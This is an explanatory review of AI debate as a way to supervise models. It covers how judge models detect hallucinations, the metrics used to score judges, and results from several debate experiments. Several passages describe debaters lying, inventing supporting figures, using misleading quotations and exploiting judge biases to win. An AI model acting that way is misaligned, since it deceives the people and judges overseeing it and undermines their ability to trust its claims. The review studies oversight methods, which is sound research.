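# Can judge models in AI debate detect hallucinations? Reliability, bias and their effect on the verdict

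## How a debate is judged and what counts as a hallucination

Debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue over the answer to a question and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they state as fact things that are false or that a document they were given does not support. A debate judge therefore has to tell invented claims from true ones, often without the material that would settle the matter.

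### The protocol and its premise

Both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. In the original design, they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then names a winner. The judge's instructions can be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only by winning. The verdict serves as the reward for training the debaters, and a trained model can later answer questions without debating them.

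The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend the lie wherever the opponent attacks it, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because the debaters narrow the dispute to the point that decides the answer.

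A result from complexity theory gives the idea some formal backing. A judge that can only run quick checks on a single proposed answer can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP. The proposal treats this result as an analogy. Real judges are not reliable algorithms, and whether lying is harder than refuting a lie has to be tested in each setting.

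The premise also needs evidence that nobody can fake. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Sometimes the threat of a check is enough. In a small game by the same authors, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. If one debater lies about the colour of a spot, the other can reveal it and win, so an opponent who does not reveal the pixel has in effect conceded the point.

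### One debate, step by step

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people under rules that make the judge's view easy to follow. The case below applies those rules to an example news item from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). The debate and its percentages are illustrative. In the news item, TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and its chief executive blames supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia. Suppose a model summarises the item correctly but adds that the disruptions cost the company $150 million in cancelled orders, a figure that is not in the text.

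The judge has to decide whether the article supports the summary. Debater A is assigned to argue that it does, and debater B that it does not. Both debaters have the article, but the judge has only the summary, the question and the two answers. The judge starts by stating a probability for each side, here 50%.

Under the rules, the judge then receives both opening statements at the same time, because the dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay would give it away. A quotes the words about disruptions in Southeast Asia and presents the $150 million as a detail of the same event. The platform highlights the quotation to show that it appears word for word in the article, but the judge must decide whether it supports the claim. B says that the figure is absent and has nothing to highlight, since no short quotation can prove an absence. A judge who likes visible evidence might now lean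 slightly towards A, say at 55%.

The judge next asks A for the sentence that contains the figure. A has none and argues instead that the loss follows from the gap between expected and actual revenue. B quotes the sentence that gives both numbers and points out that the gap is $200 million and that a missed forecast is not a cancelled order. The judge can check the subtraction without the article, and it ends the debate at 95% for B.

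The extra round raised the judge's score. A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability it assigns to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time it prolongs the debate. This judge scored about −0.12 by continuing. It would have scored about −1.15 if it had stopped after the opening statements, when it gave the right answer a 45% probability.

A plain contradiction would have been easier to judge. If the summary had reported revenue of $2.5 billion, B could have refuted it with one quotation. With an invented addition, someone has to ask for a supporting quotation, and the judge has to draw the right conclusion when a debater fails to produce one. In the all-model debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge cannot ask. It reads a finished transcript, three rounds long by default, with quotations checked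 by a tool, so B would have had to press the point without the judge's help.

A debater can also win a debate without telling the truth. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to lose if a single flaw was exposed, and wanted judges to punish misleading statements even when that left the original question open. Both later experiments score the judge only on whether it picks the right answer. If a debater on the correct side invents a supporting detail and goes unchallenged, the judge can still be scored as correct for choosing that side.

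### What the judge cannot see, and what debate has to beat

TechCorp is a case of information asymmetry because the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Debate is meant for models that outperform their judges, but few did in 2018, so Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute. Michael and colleagues did this with science fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens (word fragments) on average, and each round could reveal at most 1.8% of a story. General knowledge helped little because the stories are fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

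Hiding a text from the judge is a rather artificial handicap. Kenton and colleagues point out that a superhuman system would also surpass its judge in reasoning and factual knowledge, so they added tasks in mathematics, logic and science in which judge and debaters see the same material. Those tasks have no article or certified quotations to rely on.

Experiments test whether debate helps the judge by comparing it with two simpler setups, consultancy and direct answering. In consultancy, a single model argues without an opponent for one answer, which is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would read as much per round as in a debate. They describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, where a model learns to sound right to people who cannot check it. In direct answering, the judge works alone, either without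 the source or, where one exists, with it. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates the value of an opponent. Comparing it with direct answering without the source is a harder test, because it shows whether the judge gained anything from the debate. Comparing it with direct answering with the source shows what the judge lost by not reading the source. Debate generally does better against consultancy than against direct answering, and Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time.

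### Two procedures with one name

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" concerns systems in which no judge decides the outcome. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol et al., 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of the term. In one early formulation, several copies of a model propose answers, read each other's reasoning and revise over several rounds until they agree. In another, agents argue back and forth and a judge decides. Of the 151 systems in the survey, 52.3% had the agents decide collectively, most often by majority vote, and 39.1% had a judge decide.

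Results for the group procedure are weak evidence about judges. When models exchange answers and vote, accuracy can rise because they correct one another's slips, or because several attempts are better than one. No outside judge has to compare two opposed arguments and recognise the false one, and a false belief that most of the models share will win the vote. Evidence that a skilled liar can fool a judge likewise does not show that a group of models all trying to answer correctly would go wrong.

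### Unsupported by the source, or false about the world

"Hallucination" also has two meanings. Researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source sentence, and researchers in summarisation extended it to anything the source document does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides such content into intrinsic hallucinations, which distort what the document contains, and extrinsic ones, which add what a reader could not infer from it. The $150 million is an extrinsic hallucination. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the word also came to cover false statements about the world.

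Liu, Gangal and colleagues show that the two senses of hallucination can conflict. A model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is factually correct but counts as a hallucination when judged against the passage.

In practice the senses often coincide. The 2020 study found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in its news summaries were also erroneous. The rest were true additions, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls factual hallucinations and says could improve a summary. But the 90% figure comes from summarisers of that period, and those pretrained on large amounts of text produced the highest share of true additions. Current models store far more factual knowledge, so the overlap may not be the same today.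 A claim can also be false but faithful to its source, if it repeats an error there.

To judge groundedness, a judge needs the source, or enough verified extracts from it, and has to ignore outside information. If it had learned elsewhere of a real loss of $150 million, it might accept that figure even though the article does not contain it. To judge truth about the world, it needs background knowledge, a reference it can trust, or an argument that ends in a step it can check. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) adds cases that require neither the source nor knowledge of the world. A judge can find a self-contradiction by reading the response alone, and a broken instruction by comparing the response with the prompt.

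In the debate experiments, a judge that does well on hidden stories can work out what a text contains, which is groundedness. That result doesn't show that the judge would also catch a false date given from memory, where both debaters can assert whatever they like.

A claim is harder to classify when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that any test should specify what it takes as the truth, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and their definition counts only the false ones as hallucinations. If the evaluator treats the TechCorp article as complete, the $150 million figure is false; otherwise, it is unknown until someone checks the company's accounts. The RAGTruth dataset, which consists of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, avoids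 this problem by counting both unsupported and contradictory content as hallucinated.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that rules on single claims is a classifier that can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a wrong claim, and a false rejection flags a correct one. In a debate between one right and one wrong answer, the two errors happen together, since choosing the wrong answer means rejecting the right one. Such debates also contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider plain accuracy adequate for head-to-head comparisons. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for single claims, because a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate when 5% of claims are hallucinated.

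If 50 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the hallucinated claims and 80% of the sound ones, it will flag 40 hallucinated claims and 190 sound ones. Only about 17% of those 230 flags are correct. Of the 770 claims the judge passes, 10 are hallucinated, so about 99% of its passes are correct, but 95% of the claims were sound to begin with.

The table gives the usual measures for this judge and for the same judge on 500 hallucinated and 500 sound claims. C stands for hallucinations caught, P for sound claims passed, FA for false acceptances and FR for false rejections.

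| Measure | Formula | 5% hallucinated | 50% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | FA / (C + FA) | 20% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | FR / (P + FR) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | C / (C + FR) | 17% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [C / (C + FA) + P / (P + FR)] | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | ½ [2C / (2C + FA + FR) + 2P / (2P + FA + FR)] | 0.58 | 0.80 |
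| Matthews correlation coefficient | (C·P − FA·FR) / √[(C + FR)(C + FA)(P + FR)(P + FA)] | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on hallucinated claims and its accuracy on correct ones, so it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes. Each F1 score combines the share of claims in that class that the judge identifies with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and truth, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no better than guessing. Macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient both fall when hallucinations are rare.

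There is some dispute over which metric to prefer. Collot and colleagues favour balanced accuracy because it describes the judge and not the test set. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A misses 20 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags 69. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but judge B has the higher accuracy and macro-F1. Their Matthews coefficients, computed from the same counts, are almost equal at 0.43 and 0.42. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) defend that coefficient in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, because a high value also requires most of the judge's flags and most of its passes to be correct. They advise ignoring it, however, when the mix in the test set is arbitrary, as it is in most debate experiments, where half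 of the answers are wrong by design. Balanced accuracy therefore seems the better choice for comparing judges across studies, but anyone who has to act on a single flag needs to know the judge's precision at the hallucination rate they face.

A single score can't establish whether a judge more often accepts hallucinations or rejects sound responses. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested two models on RAGTruth that both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. The model pplx, which returns only a label and a probability, falsely accepted 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and falsely rejected 3.2% of the sound ones. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol falsely accepted 5.9% and falsely rejected 28.8%. If those rates held for the 1,000 claims above, pplx would miss about 16 hallucinations, and 53% of the claims it flagged would be hallucinations; gpt-6-sol would miss 3, and 15% of its flags would be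 correct.

### Bias and random error

Error rates also don't explain why a judge errs. Random errors, such as misreading a sentence in one debate but not in the next, favour neither side over many verdicts. Judge bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something other than the correctness of the claim, such as which debater spoke first. Repetition averages out random error but does not reduce bias. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they ran each question with the answers in both orders. The average position of the judges' chosen answers did not change, and only its variance shrank.

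Bias matters more in a debate than elsewhere because the debaters are trying to win and can exploit a pattern in the judge's errors. In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread over the digits without much order. When an honest and a lying program chose the pixels, with full access to the judge, it was right 88.9% of the time, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on two digits. The liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules allowed only lit pixels, so the honest program could not point to the dark spot that would have ruled out an 8.

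A judge can also be biased in the statistical sense, producing scores that are wrong on average, even if it doesn't favor answers for their order or style. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a model is right half the time, this judge will on average score it at 60%, and a larger test will narrow the margin of error without correcting the score. In a close comparison, this error can decide the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong model ahead. Suppose a second model is also right half the time but writes more smoothly, and the judge accepts 36% of its wrong answers. It will score 63% on average, and adding questions to the test will make its lead look more certain even though the two models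 are equally accurate.

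## How well a single LLM judge detects false claims and rates arguments

A large language model (LLM) acting as a judge can spot some false or unsupported claims without reading a debate, so a debate deserves credit only for what it adds to this baseline. Researchers usually measure the baseline by giving the judge a question, a single answer and sometimes a source document, then asking whether the answer contains anything false or unsupported.

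### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers tend to mix true and false statements, so a judge usually starts by splitting the answer into short claims that each assert one thing. It tests each claim against the source, or against its own knowledge if it has no source, and reports the share that pass. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, gives that share as

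Faithᵢ = |{c ∈ S(âᵢ) : supported(c, qᵢ, cᵢ)}| / |S(âᵢ)|

Here âᵢ is the answer, S(âᵢ) is the set of claims in it, qᵢ is the question, cᵢ is the question's context, and c without a subscript is a single claim. The function "supported" is the judge's yes-or-no verdict on that claim. The hallucination score is 1 − Faithᵢ, so a higher score means a larger share of unsupported claims.

The summary of the TechCorp article splits into four claims: revenue was $2.1 billion, analysts had expected $2.3 billion, the chief executive blamed supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the disruptions cost $150 million in cancelled orders. A judge that has the article should mark the first three as supported and reject the fourth, which is invented. Faithᵢ is then 3/4, or 0.75, and the hallucination score is 0.25.

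That score depends on how the judge splits the answer into claims. If it merges the last two, the score rises to 1/3. If the model adds four more accurate claims, the score falls to 1/8, although the invented figure is still there. Mistakes can also cancel out, so a judge that accepts the invented $150 million and wrongly rejects the analysts' forecast still reports 0.25. Such a judge would be of little use in a debate, where the two sides dispute particular claims and the judge has to know which one is false.

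Cherif instructed the judge to check claims against both the supplied context and general knowledge, which makes it harder to distinguish whether a claim is supported by the context from whether it is true. For example, the Sherlock Holmes reply would pass one check and fail the other.

### HalluScan's comparison of six methods

Cherif tested this kind of judge against five other detection methods on 600 answers. Four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the dataset's correct answers.

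The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its confidence in each of its own claims from 1 to 10 | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | The model answers five times, and less overlap between the answers means a higher score | 0.638 |
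| Natural language inference | A small classifier estimates whether the evidence implies each claim | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | The method groups five answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread | 0.527 |
| LLM judge | A separate model marks each claim as supported or not | 0.510 |
| Retrieval-augmented verification | The method looks up passages and runs the inference classifier on them | 0.454 |

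The judge scored 0.510, barely better than guessing. Its raw scores rated correct answers as slightly more hallucinated than false ones, so Cherif reversed them afterwards. Without the reversal, the figure would be 0.490. Cherif also reversed the scores for semantic entropy and retrieval, which lowered the overall retrieval figure from 0.546 to 0.454.

These results are poor evidence about LLM judges in general. The paper does not name the judge model, but Cherif ran every language model on one 16-gigabyte graphics card, so the judge was presumably small. The judge gave nearly the same score to every answer. The overall figures also combine datasets with very different hallucination rates, which were 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. At those rates, a detector using only the name of each question's dataset would reach an AUROC of about 0.91, far above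 all six methods.

Self-evaluation still outperformed the judge when Cherif compared them within datasets. Its AUROC was on average 0.129 higher across nine pairings of a model with a dataset (95% confidence interval 0.079 to 0.185). It is less clear what self-evaluation measured, because Cherif first describes it as the model's ratings of its own claims but later attributes its results to similarity between responses. Cherif also found that the inference classifier tended to rate fluent text as supported even when the content was wrong, which would be harmful in a debate judge.

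### Checking claims against a source

Larger judges do much better when they have the source text. One of the harder tests is *FaithBench* (2024), a set of summaries by ten models in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. Detectors available then were right only about half the time. That figure reflects the choice of articles, which were those whose summaries existing detectors, including GPT-4o, had disagreed about most.

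On the same benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports balanced accuracies of 60.8% for Llama-3.1 8B, 77.5% for Llama-3.3 70B, 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o3-mini-high. The judges used a prompting method called FaithJudge, so the gain over the original detectors can't all be due to better models. Size made little difference for Qwen-2.5, which scored 71.9% with 7 billion parameters and 73.2% with 72 billion.

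Those figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. In the RAGTruth test by Liu, Xue and colleagues, gpt-6-sol erred mostly by rejecting sound responses. A judge that errs this way misses few hallucinations when it can read the source. But in a debate over whether the source supports a summary, it would start out too ready to believe the side arguing that the summary is unsupported.

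All of these figures treat the human labels as correct, and people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of citations that do not support the text they accompany, had two people check 100 of the verdicts of a Llama-3.1-70B judge. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and the judge agreed with them at 0.68.

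If half the claims were supported, those values would mean agreement on about 86% and 84% of them. On this narrow question, the judge therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person would, though 100 verdicts is a small sample. Disagreement between assessors also limits benchmark scores, because a judge that perfectly reproduced one assessor's verdicts would score only about 86% against the other's.

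Some disagreements come from mistakes in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for these by asking four models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, to judge benchmark examples and then re-examining cases where at least one model contradicted the human label. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, two classes of equal size ended up with 62 and 21 examples, and 12 more were set aside as ambiguous. AggreFact-XSum, another set of news summaries, changed much less, from two classes of 50 to classes of 42 and 49, with 9 ambiguous cases.

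A judge scored on the original labels would have lost marks for correct answers on the mislabelled examples. But if all four models make the same mistake as the human annotator, nobody rechecks the example, so the corrected benchmark may overrate judges that share those models' mistakes.

Some claims are open to argument and may have no correct label. *FaithBench* adds the labels "questionable" and "benign" between "consistent" and "hallucinated". Debate experiments usually allow only a right and a wrong answer, so a claim that falls between the two would make the judge look unreliable whichever side it chose.

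### When the judge does not know the answer

A judge can check answers to questions about the world against a correct reference answer, just as it checks groundedness against a source document. With a reference, grading short answers is close to a solved problem. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an LLM judge that had the correct answer in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. The judge only had to recognise whether two short answers meant the same thing.

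Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured what happens without that help. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, taking about an hour to write and check each one. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular accounting standard. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers rewrote 15 that they found to be wrong or badly reasoned.

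Six models answered all 200 questions, and the researchers collected three human grades for each of the 1,200 responses. The graders had the reference answer and were told to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. Even so, all three grades agreed on a definite verdict for only 54% of the responses, and the researchers discarded 14% as ambiguous.

Five of the models then acted as judges. Each graded responses with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it graded one response at a time, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and incorrectly.

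| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own answer | Expert answer | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own answer | Expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

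Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts less on the questions it could not answer, and no judge's agreement on those exceeded 0.18. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.81 once it had the expert's answer. Evidently it could compare a long financial calculation with a correct one, and its agreement had been low because it lacked the correct one. The small Qwen model with an expert reference agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

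The split alone does not prove that missing knowledge is to blame, because questions that a judge gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons. But the recovery with a reference strongly suggests that it is. It also matters little who writes the reference. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its own answers, which people had checked were correct, raised average agreement across the judges from 0.46 to 0.61, and expert answers raised it to 0.69.

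Judges did worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. When the researchers edited the expert answers to contain a mistake, agreement on the same questions fell to 0.21. Judges mostly erred by rejecting correct responses that did not match the faulty reference, although a few noticed the mistake and overruled it. A debater who confidently presents a false answer might mislead a judge in the same way, but Krumdick and colleagues did not test this, since none of their judges read a debate.

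In their second task, which was closer to a debate, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted a changed choice as a tie. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. Phi-4's agreement fell from 0.67 to −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

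Krumdick and colleagues point out that these pairs can be fairly easy to judge, because the two responses come from different models and may differ greatly in quality. In a debate between two copies of the same strong model, the judge would lose that clue and have to rely on what the debaters say about each other's claims.

The judges in this experiment date from 2024, and current models would answer many more of the finance questions correctly. The limit would still apply to harder questions, which are the ones debate is meant for. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a related result about measuring a model's accuracy by collecting many verdicts from a judge and using a few human-checked labels to correct for the judge's errors. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human-checked labels needed by more than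 half, so a test that would have needed 1,000 checked answers still needs at least 500.

### Rating the quality of an argument

Judging an argument is a different skill from checking a fact, because a judge might recognise a well-organised speech on a subject it knows nothing about. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested argument judging on 631 opening speeches about 76 topics. The speeches averaged 614 words, and IBM had collected them to evaluate Project Debater, its system for debating people. Human experts delivered 152 of them, and automatic systems produced or assembled the rest.

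Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 language models rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that a speech was a good opening speech for its side. Fifteen experienced raters had already done the same for each speech. Several of the larger models agreed with individual raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B agreed with them slightly more closely. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. The reasoning model o3 also did relatively poorly, so strong general ability does not guarantee close agreement with human raters.

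The better judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower marks. Qwen-72B scored the human speeches at about 4, close to the human raters' average. It gave about 1.5 to speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, almost two points below what people gave them. These lower marks would matter less in a debate, where the judge only has to choose the better side, than in a task where the judge had to pass every speech above a fixed mark.

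Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the strongest judges rated these above the speeches by human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so the result does not show that GPT-4.1's speeches were better. The human speeches were transcripts of spoken performances, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. The researchers accept that a preference for polished style may have contributed to the scores.

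In an analysis of the reasons that one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave for its marks, the most common reasons concerned qualities such as coherence, relevance, persuasiveness and the strength of the arguments. Comments on the use of evidence were rarer.

None of this tests whether a judge rewards true conclusions, because a topic such as "We should further exploit genetic engineering" has no correct answer to compare with the score. The human ratings also combine factual accuracy, relevance, style and strength of argument in one number, so a speech with an invented statistic could score well without anyone noticing. The data contain only opening speeches, so the judges never saw an opponent challenge a claim.

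*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test. In a proposer-critic debate, a "Constructor" builds a case, an "Auditor" looks for flaws in it, and a third model reads both and gives the final answer. A separate judge gives each debater's reasoning a mark from 1 to 3 for each of three criteria: following instructions, justifying claims, and basing those claims on specific evidence. The marks add up to a total, Q, between 3 and 9. If the judge finds a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a serious contradiction, Q becomes 0.

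In the TechCorp debate, debater A might defend the invented $150 million figure with a real quotation about the disruptions and clear reasoning. A judge that missed the invention could give A all 9 points, while one that noticed it should give 0. The rubric sets the maximum penalty for hallucination, but a judge can apply it only after detecting the hallucination, which depends on the same ability the earlier benchmarks measured.

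The study compares these marks with log-probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes, and the logarithms of those probabilities roughly indicate its confidence. The idea is that a model might write less confidently when its reasoning is weak. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini argued over how to score school essays, and GPT-5-mini judged the arguments.

Confidence correlated modestly with the judge's marks. Its rank correlation with the total mark was 0.350 for the Constructor and 0.202 for the Auditor. The correlations were lower for use of evidence, the mark most closely related to hallucination, at 0.289 and 0.103. Confidence was better at predicting which responses the judge would flag for a critical failure, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor.

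Those numbers are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of the log-probabilities from different parts of the response and reported the strongest result for each mark. The critical-failure flags also came from GPT-5-mini, so the AUROC of 0.804 measures how well the Constructor's confidence predicted the judge's objections, some of which may have been wrong.

*The Confident Liar* is designed to compare the judge's marks with whether the final answer is correct, which is the comparison that matters most for debate. The design includes a category for debates with good reasoning and a wrong answer, and planned tests on mathematics and factual questions, where correct answers exist. But the reported results cover only essay scoring and compare the marks with confidence, not with correct answers, so they don't show whether a high score for argument predicts a true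 conclusion.

The finance experiment offers some indirect evidence that the quality of an argument often doesn't track whether its conclusion is correct. Its judges read complete responses and could reason at length before giving a verdict. If wrong conclusions usually came with visibly worse reasoning, the judges should have been able to reject them without knowing the answer. But they agreed poorly with the experts on the questions they could not answer themselves. Invalid reasoning can also reach the right answer, as it did in some of the faulty MT-Bench references. Until someone measures the link directly, a high mark for argument is weak evidence for a conclusion that the judge could not have reached itself.

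## What debate adds to a judge's accuracy

An opposing debater can show a judge evidence it has not seen, or give it a reason to doubt an answer it would otherwise accept. Debate has improved judges' accuracy most when the judge cannot read the source and depends on the debaters for evidence. When the judge and debaters all see the same material, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and they depend heavily on which models take part.

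### When the judge cannot read the source

Most of the evidence on hidden sources comes from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debate experiments use its hard questions, which most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the text but right when they had unlimited time. Each debate keeps only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

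In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran the first experiments, in which people debated each other. Each side had one turn in one experiment and two in another. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues found a clear gain from debate a year later with skilled debaters, most of them from a university debate team. Human judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The gain disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. One reason is that GPT-4 lied badly, so judges could often recognize the wrong answer without an opponent's help. Judges chose the right answer 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong one, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did.

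Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between models made judges more accurate. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model selected the most persuasive one. They also measured how accurate judges were without help, which Michael and colleagues had not done.

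| Debaters | Judges | No assistance | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | LLMs | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An LLM judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. Khan and colleagues had to run every debate in both orders and cap speech length because their LLM judges had position and verbosity biases.

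Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. Filtering verdicts by the judges' stated confidence was more useful. When Khan and colleagues discarded finished-transcript verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

The opponent seems to help the judge more by selecting different evidence than by showing more of the source. In the human experiments, consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates 3.5%, yet the judges did better with debate. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 mistaken verdicts in each condition. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. That cannot happen in the same way in a debate, because the opponent has a strong incentive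 to reveal the missing passage.

In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. One mistake could have several causes. Khan and colleagues found much the same when they read the debates their human judges got wrong. The most common cause was a weak case from the correct side, usually with badly chosen quotations.

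### What a quote checker can catch

These results depend on a tool that checks quotations. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a debater can put a passage in quotation tags, and a program then searches the story for it. The program marks the quotation as verified if the wording matches and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

The tool reliably catches one kind of hallucination, the invented quotation. A debater can pass off a made-up sentence as part of the story only if the judge ignores the mark.

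However, the program only compares wording, so it cannot tell whether a genuine quotation supports the claim next to it. In the TechCorp example, a debater could quote "$2.3 billion" from the article and claim that this was the company's revenue. The checker would verify the quotation because the figure appears in the article, even though it is the amount analysts had expected. A debater could also quote a character who is lying, or end a quotation just before a sentence that reverses its meaning. Nothing checks the prose around the quotations, so a debater can still invent claims there.

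An opponent can deal with some of this by quoting the rest of the sentence. The checker does a different job, and a judge needs both. Without the checker, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not find out. The judge also could not tell whether the opponent's story was true.

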